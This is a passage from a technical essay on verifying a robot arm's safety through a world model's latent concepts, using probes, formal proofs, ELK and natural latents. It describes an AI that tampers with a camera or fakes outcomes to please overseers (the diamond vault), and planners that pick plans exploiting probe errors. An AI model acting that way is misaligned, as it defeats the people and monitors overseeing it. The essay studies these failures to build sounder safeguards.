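where $m$ is the number of frames per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.9, 30,000 frames are worth only about 333 independent cases. They would support a miss rate of roughly 1 in 110, not 1 in 10,000. The van's 30 correct braking decisions raise the same problem, since they came from six trials. Thirty independent successes would limit the failure rate to about 10 per cent, but six would limit it only to 39 per cent. Mootz and colleagues avoided this by using just one hazard from each recording for calibration.

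Separate approaches can also share a cause of failure. If the same five volunteers stage all 30,000 cases in the same overalls, the test provides little evidence about a visitor in a dark coat. The auditor should vary the people, clothing, lighting and camera conditions, and count cases by the factor most likely to cause shared errors. If engineers fix a miss and rerun the same cases, a perfect score partly reflects the fix for those cases, so the bound requires new cases.

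Conditions may also change after the test. A filter that slows the arm earlier may lead people to walk closer to it, producing situations the test did not include. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

Finally, the bound applies to the mix of dangers in the test. Suppose 29,700 of the 30,000 cases involve standing people and 300 involve people lying down. A test with no misses then supports a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate for that mix, but only 1 in 100 for people lying down. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each kind of danger requires about 30,000 independent cases of each kind.

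## When the model's categories differ from the specification's

A world model can predict perfectly and still have no variable, or simple function of variables, that corresponds to "person", "harm" or "consent". More labels and better probes cannot fix this, because there is no such variable or function to find. An ontology is the set of categories that a model or specification uses to divide up the world, and researchers call the task of matching two ontologies "ontology identification".

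A concept that is hard to read out is a different problem from a mismatch in categories. For example, V-JEPA 2 spreads the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, but every moving ball has a direction, and a large enough readout recovers it.

### Vague, historical and composite concepts

"A person is within reach" is ambiguous even though it compares a distance with 0.9 metres. Suppose a worker stands 1.2 metres from the arm's base and holds a broom whose end is 0.5 metres from the base. The arm could injure the worker by hitting the broom. Two careful engineers might label this scene differently, and scanner measurements can't determine which label is right.

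Consent depends on history and intention. Suppose the speed rule exempted technicians who had agreed to work beside the moving arm. The room could look the same whether a technician agreed that morning or refused, so consent is not a function $c(s)$ of the room's current physical state. Storing consent also wouldn't improve the predictions of a model trained on footage if the technician would move the same way for the next two seconds in either case.

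The arm could harm someone by striking them, crushing a hand against the bench or burning a finger with a hot part. These harms depend on different quantities (force, pressure and temperature), and a model might represent some of them well and others not at all. It might have no single variable that rises with harm in general.

### Goals defined in a model that is later replaced

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the problem for an agent that replaces its own model of the world. Programmers might tell an agent that uses classical physics to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define through the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

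The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which every model must predict. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent might manipulate the sensors.

He proposes translating the goal instead. If $U$ assigns a value to each state of the old model $O_0$, and $\phi$ converts states of the new model $O_1$ into states of the old one, then

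$$U \circ \phi : O_1 \to \mathbb{R}$$

assigns a value to each new state. The map $\phi$ can return probabilities over several old states. De Blanc chooses it together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model. The two models should also agree on what the sensors will show.

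In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. The best map his program found in ten runs matched the new end cells to the old ones, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, because that cell keeps a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0.

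The result would be less clear if the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell. The new fourth cell would then have a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of 0.496. The agent could know it was in the middle cell and still get this intermediate value, because the old goal does not determine what that cell is worth. The worker with the broom is a similar case.

In an audit, the readout $q$ corresponds to $\phi$ and the speed rule corresponds to $U$. De Blanc's method needs no labels, but he calls it ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones, so it could not handle 512 continuous variables.

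### Readouts that translate and readouts that imitate people

Auditors usually fit readouts to labels, which creates another difficulty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), then at the Alignment Research Center, explain it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after various actions and picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video, but the video doesn't reveal it. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the model's internal state.

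"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contrasts two reporters, which are systems that answer questions using a world model's internal state. A direct translator converts that state into human concepts and answers from the result. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and answers as that person would.

Suppose people label two-second clips from the workshop by whether anyone is within the arm's reach. In one clip, a colleague is hidden behind a tall crate beside the arm. The model's latent state includes the colleague because earlier footage showed them walking there.

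| Scene | Truth | Label from the clip | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in plain view beside the arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty room | No | No | No | No |
| Colleague hidden behind the crate | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, and training could produce either one. Adding scenes like the third makes the problem worse because it favours the human simulator. If ten of 10,000 clips were mislabelled in this way, the human simulator would match every label, while the direct translator would appear to make ten errors.

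Better-informed labellers solve only part of the problem. A volunteer could hide behind the crate and then label the clip correctly, and that label would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. Christiano and colleagues reply that training might instead produce a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. This reporter would pass all such tests but still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

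Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the prediction model's terms. But if the prediction model is large and works at a very low level, even the definition of "person" could be longer than the model of human reasoning. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the prediction model's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories a human would find plausible.

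These counterexamples are worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one possible model that defeats it, so the counterexamples show that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not how often training produces a human simulator. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. They consider only questions with unambiguous answers, which leaves out cases such as the broom.

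The workshop's depth scanners remove part of the problem, since their measurements do not depend on what a viewer would believe. But the readout might still learn to predict the scanners' measurements instead of the distance itself. The two would differ wherever the scanners fail, perhaps on a mirror or very dark clothing. An auditor can test for this by measuring some of those scenes another way. The problem is harder to avoid with labels for harm or consent, because they often come from human judgement.

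### When different models must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the researcher John Wentworth, gives some reason for optimism. The review *Natural Abstractions* summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If this is true, a good world model would tend to represent people, because doing so is an efficient way to predict a room with people in it.

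Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when such agreement is certain. Take two models, A and B, that make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the observations:

$$P_A(X_1, X_2) = P_B(X_1, X_2), \qquad X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda^A, \qquad X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda^B .$$

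The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Wentworth and Lorell call the independence condition mediation. They prove that $\Lambda^A$ is certain to be a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent variable B uses, if and only if either observation alone determines it:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions, redundancy and mediation. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. It can be determined from any moderately large chunk of the gas (redundancy), and once it is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about those of a distant one (mediation).

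Redundancy is enough for $\Lambda^B$ to determine $\Lambda^A$. Once $\Lambda^B$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda^A$, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so $\Lambda^B$ fixes the value of $\Lambda^A$. Redundancy is also necessary, because B could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$.

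Approximate versions also hold. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then B's latent variable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about A's.

In the workshop, let $X_1$ be the last second of footage and $X_2$ the next second. A good latent state contains all the past information that helps predict the future, so it should satisfy mediation. Whether somebody is in the room is usually clear from either clip alone, because people rarely enter or leave within two seconds. The latent state must therefore contain this information, at least approximately. The argument is weaker for "within reach", which can change between the clips, and it does not apply to consent, which neither clip shows.

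Even where the theorem applies, it does not limit how complicated the function is, so an auditor may be unable to find it. Natural latents also do not always exist. And real models agree only approximately in their predictions, and a small disagreement can make their natural latents very different. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in $2^{50}$. By a standard measure, their predictions then differ by only about 50 bits, but the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none. The post suggests that this measure may be a poor way to judge whether two agents' beliefs are close.

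### Whether separately trained models converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

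One common test runs the same inputs through two networks and checks how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both. If six of an input's ten nearest neighbours match, that input scores 0.6, and the final score is the average across all inputs. Other tests compare the overall geometry of the two representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more similar by chance. Wider networks get higher chance scores on comparisons of overall geometry. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (288 for networks with 12 and 24 layers), and researchers often report only the best pair. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs were paired and measuring how high the scores could go by chance. After this correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared.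 Networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

That dispute is unresolved. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the disappearance can result from applying the correction to the best of many layer pairs, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of predictor on the outputs of different frozen image encoders, in five simulated tasks. During training, predictors with two other transformer encoders came to share more nearest neighbours with a reference model, which also used a transformer. A predictor with a convolutional encoder, an older design, stayed far from the reference. They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained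 adapters between them. In a simple maze, the combined models reached the goal in 72 to 90 per cent of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, they succeeded in 0 to 64 per cent, although two of the three original models had reached 86 and 90 per cent.

Convergence between models would make audits less work, because a readout might transfer from one model to the next. It would not show that the shared categories are human ones. Two workshop models could both group a crouching person with the trolleys, because the person and the trolleys block a similar patch of floor. The models' categories would then match each other but not the specification. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that, without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation.

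### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In physics, researchers know which concepts a model should have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next.

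Their inductive-bias test examines how a model generalises from little data. They created 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state and fine-tuned the model on each. They then compared its predictions for other orbits with those of a reference model that was given the true state. A model that used Newtonian concepts should give related outputs for orbits in similar states. This model often failed to do so, and it also often gave related outputs for orbits in different states.

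The team also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the reference model.

A second experiment used the board game Othello, where the true state is the position of the pieces. Two scores summarise how a model behaves after further training on small data sets with random labels for each board:

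$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same output} \mid \text{same board}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = P(\text{different output} \mid \text{different boards}).$$

A model that gave every board the same output would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. Training on Othello games lowered D-IB for all five architectures, so the models were more likely to treat different boards as the same. They tended to do this with boards that allowed the same next moves. A model trained to output the whole board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

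A workshop model could do the same. A person lying motionless under a blanket and a heap of blankets might produce identical footage for the next two seconds, so a model could merge them without making its predictions less accurate, even though the speed rule must treat them differently.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the orbit result depends heavily on design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and a linear readout of the symbols' learned representations recovered position with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the model could use:

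| Past positions available | Linear readout of force | Linear readout of the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the model represented forces, as Newton did. Given 100, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately. An auditor whose specification mentioned force would therefore find a worse match in the more accurate model. The mismatch is in how the information is represented, because the planet's position alone determines the force in this simplified simulation. Liu and colleagues used linear readouts and reported the best layer, so their results do not show that the two-position model would pass the inductive-bias test.

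### Evidence that would favour each side

The disagreement is partly about which models and concepts people have in mind, and an auditor can test it one concept at a time.

| Test | Result that favours a match | Result that favours a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a readout to a few labels, then try unfamiliar people and postures | It still works | Each new kind of scene needs its own labels |
| Use scenes that fool the labellers but not a separate measurement | The readout agrees with the measurement | The readout agrees with the labellers |
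| Train models with different encoders and designs | A simple readout works for all of them | The readout's form changes from model to model |
| Improve the model's predictions | The readout becomes simpler or more accurate | The readout becomes more complicated or less accurate |

A bad result in the first two tests could also come from poor training data, so the auditor should repeat them with better labels before concluding that the model's categories differ from the specification's.

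Evidence is mixed on whether a model's categories will match human ones. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the relevant categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found stable categories in two language models, including one connected with personhood, but also distinctions that go beyond the standard human labels, such as one between large and small numbers. A model trained on camera footage seems likely to have a category that matches a visible body in a room, since bodies persist and explain much of the footage, but there is little reason to expect it to have one that matches consent.

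### What an auditor can do when no match exists

The auditor can change the concept from "a person is within reach" to, for example, "anything larger than a fist that is not part of the empty workshop is within reach". This covers the broom and the blanket, and the model needs no category for people. The arm will also slow down for trolleys, and someone must still show that the new rule covers every case that was dangerous under the old one. For consent, the rule could refer to a switch that the technician has to keep pressed. The controller would read the switch directly, so the auditor would not have to find the technician's intentions in the latent state.

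If a concept splits into several conditions, the auditor can use several readouts. For harm, separate readouts might cover blows, crushing, burns and cuts, with the arm slowing if any of them detects danger. In the worst case their miss rates add up, so to keep the total below one in 1,000, each of the four could miss at most one in 4,000. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 12,000 independent cases per readout, with no misses. A readout for burns might also need a temperature sensor, as the wax experiment showed.

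The auditor could treat disputed cases as unsafe by fitting a separate readout to the labels of each of several engineers who interpret the rule differently, and letting the arm move fast only if every readout indicates that nobody is within reach. If people approach ten times an hour, one approach in 20 is disputed, and each dispute slows the arm for 30 seconds, then disputes slow the arm for an average of 15 seconds an hour. This works only if some action is safe under every interpretation. Slowing down usually is, but not if the arm is holding a hot part that it must quickly move away from somebody.

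Agreement among the readouts is weak evidence if all their labels come from people who watched the same footage. Every labeller would miss a colleague hidden behind the crate, and the readouts might then agree that nobody was there. At least one readout should therefore rely on a different kind of measurement, such as a pressure-sensitive mat on the floor.

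## What a concept probe adds to a safety proof, and what it leaves unproved

A probe lets an engineer write a safety rule in terms that a verifier can check. The proof covers the probe's readings, and only tests can show whether those readings correspond to people.

### The workshop argument, line by line

A stricter rule than the workshop's speed limit is that the arm must not move at all while a person is within reach. The arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, which is four steps at ten images a second, so the controller has to act on predictions. At every step, the probe reads the current latent state and 100 sampled rollouts. It fires if, for any $k$ from 0 to 4, the shortest distance it reads $k$ steps ahead is at most $1.0 + 0.01k$ metres. Each threshold is the 0.9-metre reach plus the error that the workshop claim allows.

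| Line | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm must be stationary whenever anyone is within 0.9 metres of its base | A decision by people |
| 2 | The lowest reading $k$ steps ahead exceeds the true distance by at most $0.10 + 0.01k$ metres | Empirical |
| 3 | If somebody is within reach at step $t$, the probe fires at every step from $t-4$ to $t$ | Theorem, if line 2 holds |
| 4 | Whenever the probe fires, the controller commands a stop | Theorem about the software |
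| 5 | The arm is stationary 0.4 seconds after a stop command that stays in force | Empirical |
| 6 | The arm is stationary whenever anyone is within reach | Follows if lines 2 to 5 hold |

Line 3 is arithmetic. The verifier proves line 4, and an engineer can make the proof easy by adding a few lines of code that override the controller whenever the probe fires. Without the override, the verifier has to analyse the probe and a neural controller together. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the standard query language for neural network verifiers cannot express a property of several networks at once, so the engineer would first have to merge the probe and controller into one network.

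Line 4 would be true even if the probe were useless. A probe that always returned 5 metres would never fire, so the controller could never fail to respond to it, and the arm could hit somebody at full speed without contradicting the theorem. Under the workshop claim, errors may also exceed the limits in one approach in 1,000, so the argument does not rule out the arm continuing to move near somebody that often.

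The probe still contributes a lot because it confines all the doubt about perception to line 2, which has a number that tests can refute. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same benefit in general terms. It writes a perception system's output as $y_k = g(x_k) + v_k$, the true quantity plus an error, so a verifier needs only a bound on $v_k$ and does not have to model cameras and images.

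The perception contracts of Miao and colleagues similarly separate proof from testing. A verifier can prove that a system stays safe if its perception satisfies the contract, for example that a car stays in its lane, but researchers usually test whether the real perception system satisfies the contract rather than prove it.

### Specifications that contain a neural network

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The workshop rule belongs at level 4, where a specification is a logical formula with uninterpreted neural components. The formula specifies how these components combine with the rest of the rule, but not what they mean. It defines "whenever" and "stop" exactly, but "a person is within reach" means whatever the network computes.

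*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) makes the same distinction in medicine. A model generates findings and a diagnosis from a medical image. Software translates the findings into structured evidence, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of clinical rules, which a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. The check deliberately excludes visual perception, so if the model reports a shadow that is not on the image, the solver can still approve the diagnosis that follows from it.

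### Con_spec: a proof attempt with concepts from CLIP

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues tried to prove properties of an image classifier in terms of human concepts. The classifier, ResNet18, sorts photographs into ten classes such as truck, car and frog. The photographs come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images labelled for 18 attributes, including wheels and ears.

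Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. One is that the classifier assigns an image to a class, and the other is that one concept is more strongly present in the image than another. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

requires that whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears.

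To measure strength, the team used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns both into vectors in the same space. For each concept, the team averaged the vectors of many captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction $v_{\text{con}}$. ResNet18 has its own representation $z$ of each image, also 512 numbers long, so they fitted a map $Mz + d$ that takes it as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of a concept is then

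$$\text{strength}(\text{con}) = \cos(Mz + d,\ v_{\text{con}}).$$

This is in effect a linear probe whose labels come from CLIP instead of people.

Mangal and colleagues prove that checking a property on a set of images is equivalent to checking it on the images' representations, so the solver does not need to analyse the layers that process pixels. ResNet18's last layer is linear, and comparing two strengths cancels the length of $Mz + d$. Searching for a counterexample therefore only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, which took a few seconds at most.

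The team used the attribute labels to write 522 comparisons that should hold, and tried to prove only those that held for over 95 per cent of the relevant training images. The solver searched for the largest violation within boxes, in which each of the 512 numbers varies between two limits. The table covers the truck and car classes.

| Model | Region searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP itself | Boxes reaching 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the class average | A counterexample in every case; the violation grew from about 0.3 to about 6 with the size of the box |
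| ResNet18 | The smallest box around all images it assigned to the class | The largest violations |
| ResNet18 | The smallest box around the images it assigned correctly | Smaller violations |
| ResNet18 | 11 tighter boxes for trucks and 10 for cars | Smaller violations overall; every property held in three boxes, each containing a single image |

A proof about a single image is no stronger than a test on that image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large models but that the properties hold only in small regions.

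A box also contains vectors that no photograph would produce, so the counterexamples do not show that the classifier is faulty. Suppose two of the numbers in each vector range from 0 to 1 and are always equal in real images. The smallest box around the images' vectors still includes the point $(1, 0)$. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such points, and note that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs exactly. A workshop verifier would have the same problem, since a large box of latent states would include impossible scenes that make the proof fail, while a small one might leave out a scene with a real visitor.

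### What depends on CLIP

Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to how they measure concepts. They checked these measurements statistically. On photographs of trucks, CLIP's comparisons mostly came out as expected, except those involving the concept "text". The map from ResNet18 to CLIP had an $R^2$ of 0.786, so it lost some information.

ResNet18 classified a photograph of a plane as a ship, although CLIP recognised the plane from the image. After the mapping, ResNet18's representation still resembled a ship in CLIP. The prediction and the concept strengths both came from this faulty representation, so they could agree with each other and satisfy a specification while both were wrong. A workshop probe and controller that read the same latent state could likewise fail together.

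Con_spec's comparisons are also relative, so an empty room could score higher for "person" than for "trolley", and no comparison gives a distance in metres. CLIP removes the need for hand-labelled images, but the depth scanners are a better source of labels for the workshop rule.

### From proofs to monitors, and to whole systems

Several of the same researchers later used concept comparisons to detect errors (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*). They recorded which comparisons hold for each image, then compared the pattern for a new image with the typical patterns for right and wrong answers. This detected about 80 per cent of ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks, so it is useful as an extra safeguard but too weak to be the only one. They traced about 90 per cent of successful attacks, and about 40 per cent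 of ordinary mistakes, to the encoder. Errors that start there are the hardest to catch with a proof about the layers after the encoder.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses no named concepts. It defines each condition by how far an observed image is from reference images in an encoder's latent space, and combines these conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until". One example requires that a gripper is not holding an object. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, when the gripper takes hold and the distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409.

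Kapoor and colleagues calibrate thresholds with conformal prediction, which gives statistical guarantees if new data resemble the calibration data. These guarantees don't cover whether the alarms mean what the engineer intended, so the team checks that separately by comparing the alarms with the true states in experiments.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses the camera, controller and physical system together, replacing the camera with a learned model of what it would observe in each state. The method divides the starting states into cells and first simulates many samples from each to look for failures. It then bounds every observation the learned model can produce, every action the controller can take in response and every state that can follow. These bounds are sound for the learned model, so someone still has to show that the real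 camera's observations stay within them.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) expresses the uncertainty about perception as confidence intervals and verifies the safety property for every system consistent with them. A separate, final validation step addresses whether the verification's assumptions hold where people use the system.

### How small errors accumulate

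The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, falls quickly. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and the workshop's ten steps a second:

| Steps | Operating time | Guaranteed probability of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 90% |
| 10,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 37% |
| 36,000 | 1 hour | 2.7% |

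A 99 per cent guarantee over 100,000 hours, or 3.6 billion steps, would need an $\epsilon$ of about three in a trillion.

The formula multiplies the probabilities of getting through each step, so $\epsilon$ must bound the probability of an error at each step given that there were no earlier errors. If an auditor knows only that each step's overall error probability is at most $\epsilon$, they can guarantee only a $1 - n\epsilon$ probability of getting through $n$ steps without an error, which is zero after 10,000 steps.

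Both formulas give a minimum, and the real system may do much better. Suppose the probe is wrong in one frame in 10,000 on average, but its errors come in runs of 100 frames. Then 10,000 frames contain 0.01 runs on average, and the chance of no error is about 99 per cent. But each run lasts ten seconds, long enough for somebody to walk up to the arm.

An average test error cannot be used as the formula's $\epsilon$. If people crouch behind a trolley in one frame in 10,000 and the probe always misses them there, these misses add only 0.0001 to the average error, even though the error probability for a crouching person is 1. Classical methods of computing which states a system can reach therefore require a worst-case error limit that holds at every time step. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* instead uses error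 limits that depend on the state, so a proof can allow for larger errors where perception is poor without assuming them everywhere.

### Planners that find the probe's mistakes

A planner compares many command sequences and chooses the best one that the safety rule permits. This search can make the probe's mistakes far more common in the chosen plans than in test data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general effect, in which optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The search also determines which parts of the model matter most.

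Suppose a planner examines 10,000 dangerous plans, and the probe has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of misreading each as safe. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

If dangerous plans are faster because the arm doesn't wait for people to move away, the planner will tend to choose the dangerous plan that passed the check. The same happens with errors in metres. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, the highest reading among 1,000 equally dangerous plans will be too high by about 0.10 metres on average.

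Errors are rarely independent in practice, and the planner can repeatedly find plans that trigger a systematic error. In the workshop, a raised arm might block the ceiling camera's view of a person and make the predicted distance jump. Plans that raise the arm would then keep the probe from firing, so the planner would select them, even though nobody designed it to hide people.

The solver that Mangal and colleagues used also runs this kind of search, and it found a violation in every region of CLIP's representation space that it searched. A planner has less freedom because it can reach only the latent states that some sequence of commands produces. Even so, tests on recorded commands are not enough for line 2. The auditor should also test the probe on plans that the planner selects, and repeat those tests whenever the planner changes.

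### Conservative limits, several probes and monitors

Critics object that such a proof is about a model, not the world. Nora Ammann accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* but argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI makes them explicit. Engineers can then make each assumption more cautious or check it during operation.

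A cautious model can be right without being precise. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. In the workshop, the engineer could drop the learned predictions and assume that any part of a person may move towards the arm at up to 2 metres a second, or 0.8 metres while the arm stops. The controller would stop the arm at any current reading of

$$0.9 + 0.8 + 0.10 = 1.8 \text{ metres}$$

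or less. The proof would no longer depend on the latent dynamics, only on the current reading, the arm's brakes and the assumed top speed. The cost is that somebody working quietly 1.7 metres away would keep the arm stopped.

Stopping the arm whenever any of several probes fires can reduce the number of missed people, but each added probe brings its own false alarms. Two probes that each miss one approach in 1,000 would both miss the same approach one time in a million if their failures were independent. If one miss in ten had a cause that made both probes miss, the combined rate would be about one in 10,000. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data create these common failures, so a second sensor helps more than a second probe on the same latent state.

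A monitor can check line 2 while the arm works, if the depth scanners stay in place. It can compare each prediction with the distance the scanners measure moments later, and switch to a slow backup controller when the error is too large. This can prevent a systematic fault from continuing for hours, but it cannot prevent the first error.

Ammann also suggests proving safety over short periods. In one design, a verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still make the system safe after the next two or more steps. The workshop arm could repeat this check ten times a second. Short periods limit how far the predictions can drift, but they don't help if the probe repeatedly fails to detect the same person.

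### What access to latent variables would buy

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic accepted that the approach would work if developers had access to all the important latent variables of a model that predicts them as well as the AI system does, and a formal definition of harm in terms of those variables. The sceptic argued that gaining this access "is just the ELK problem" (eliciting latent knowledge), which the vault and the diamond illustrate. If developers solved it, people could usually judge for themselves whether the predicted values meant harm, so the formal definition would add little.

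A defender of the framework largely agreed about models trained on raw sensor data. Extracting variables from them would probably require solving ELK or interpretability, and the defender was not optimistic about doing so. But the defender argued that developers could train a model to predict the required variables directly, or build one by hand with help from language models. A directly trained model would still be a black box, but it would be easy to tell whether it predicted harm.

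The sceptic doubted that such a model would generalise beyond examples that people can label, where anyone can train a model to report whether the diamond is in the vault. The defender replied that the proofs would cover only situations similar to the training data. In chess, for example, human testers may overlook a way to beat a program, but a proof relative to a learned model of the rules would cover every possible reply for a given number of moves. The defender conceded that the program might exploit errors in that model, as a planner might.

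They also disagreed about how much a model has to predict. The sceptic expected safety variables to depend on so much else that predicting them would be as hard as predicting the world. The defender pointed out that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake without modelling everything about the climate.

The workshop's distance rule is a favourable example for the defender because scanners can label the distance, and over 0.4 seconds it depends on little more than where people are and how fast they can move. The sceptic's case is stronger when the rule forbids harm in general, because people would have to judge what to label as harm, and the harm might appear weeks later, after a chain of events that no camera recorded.

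## Neural world models trained to use human concepts

Developers can train a world model so that its latent state consists of named concepts, so they don't have to search for those concepts afterwards. In the workshop, one variable could be "near", true when a person is within reach, and another could be "still", true when the arm is not moving. A verifier could then refer to "near" without a probe. Training encourages each variable to match its name but doesn't guarantee it, so an auditor still has to check.

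Most research on this idea concerns classifiers. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from an image, then predicts a label from those concepts. For example, it might report black wings and a medium-sized body before it names a bird's species. Developers often train both stages together by minimising

$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal L_{\text{label}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count. In a world model, the latent dynamics take the place of the second stage and have to predict the next state.

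### Concept-Grounded World Models

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM) built for two simple grid games. In one, Two Rooms, an agent must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. The grid has 135 cells and the model uses six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door), so its latent state has 810 numbers. Each number is the degree of truth, from 0 to 1, of a statement such as "there is lava in this cell".

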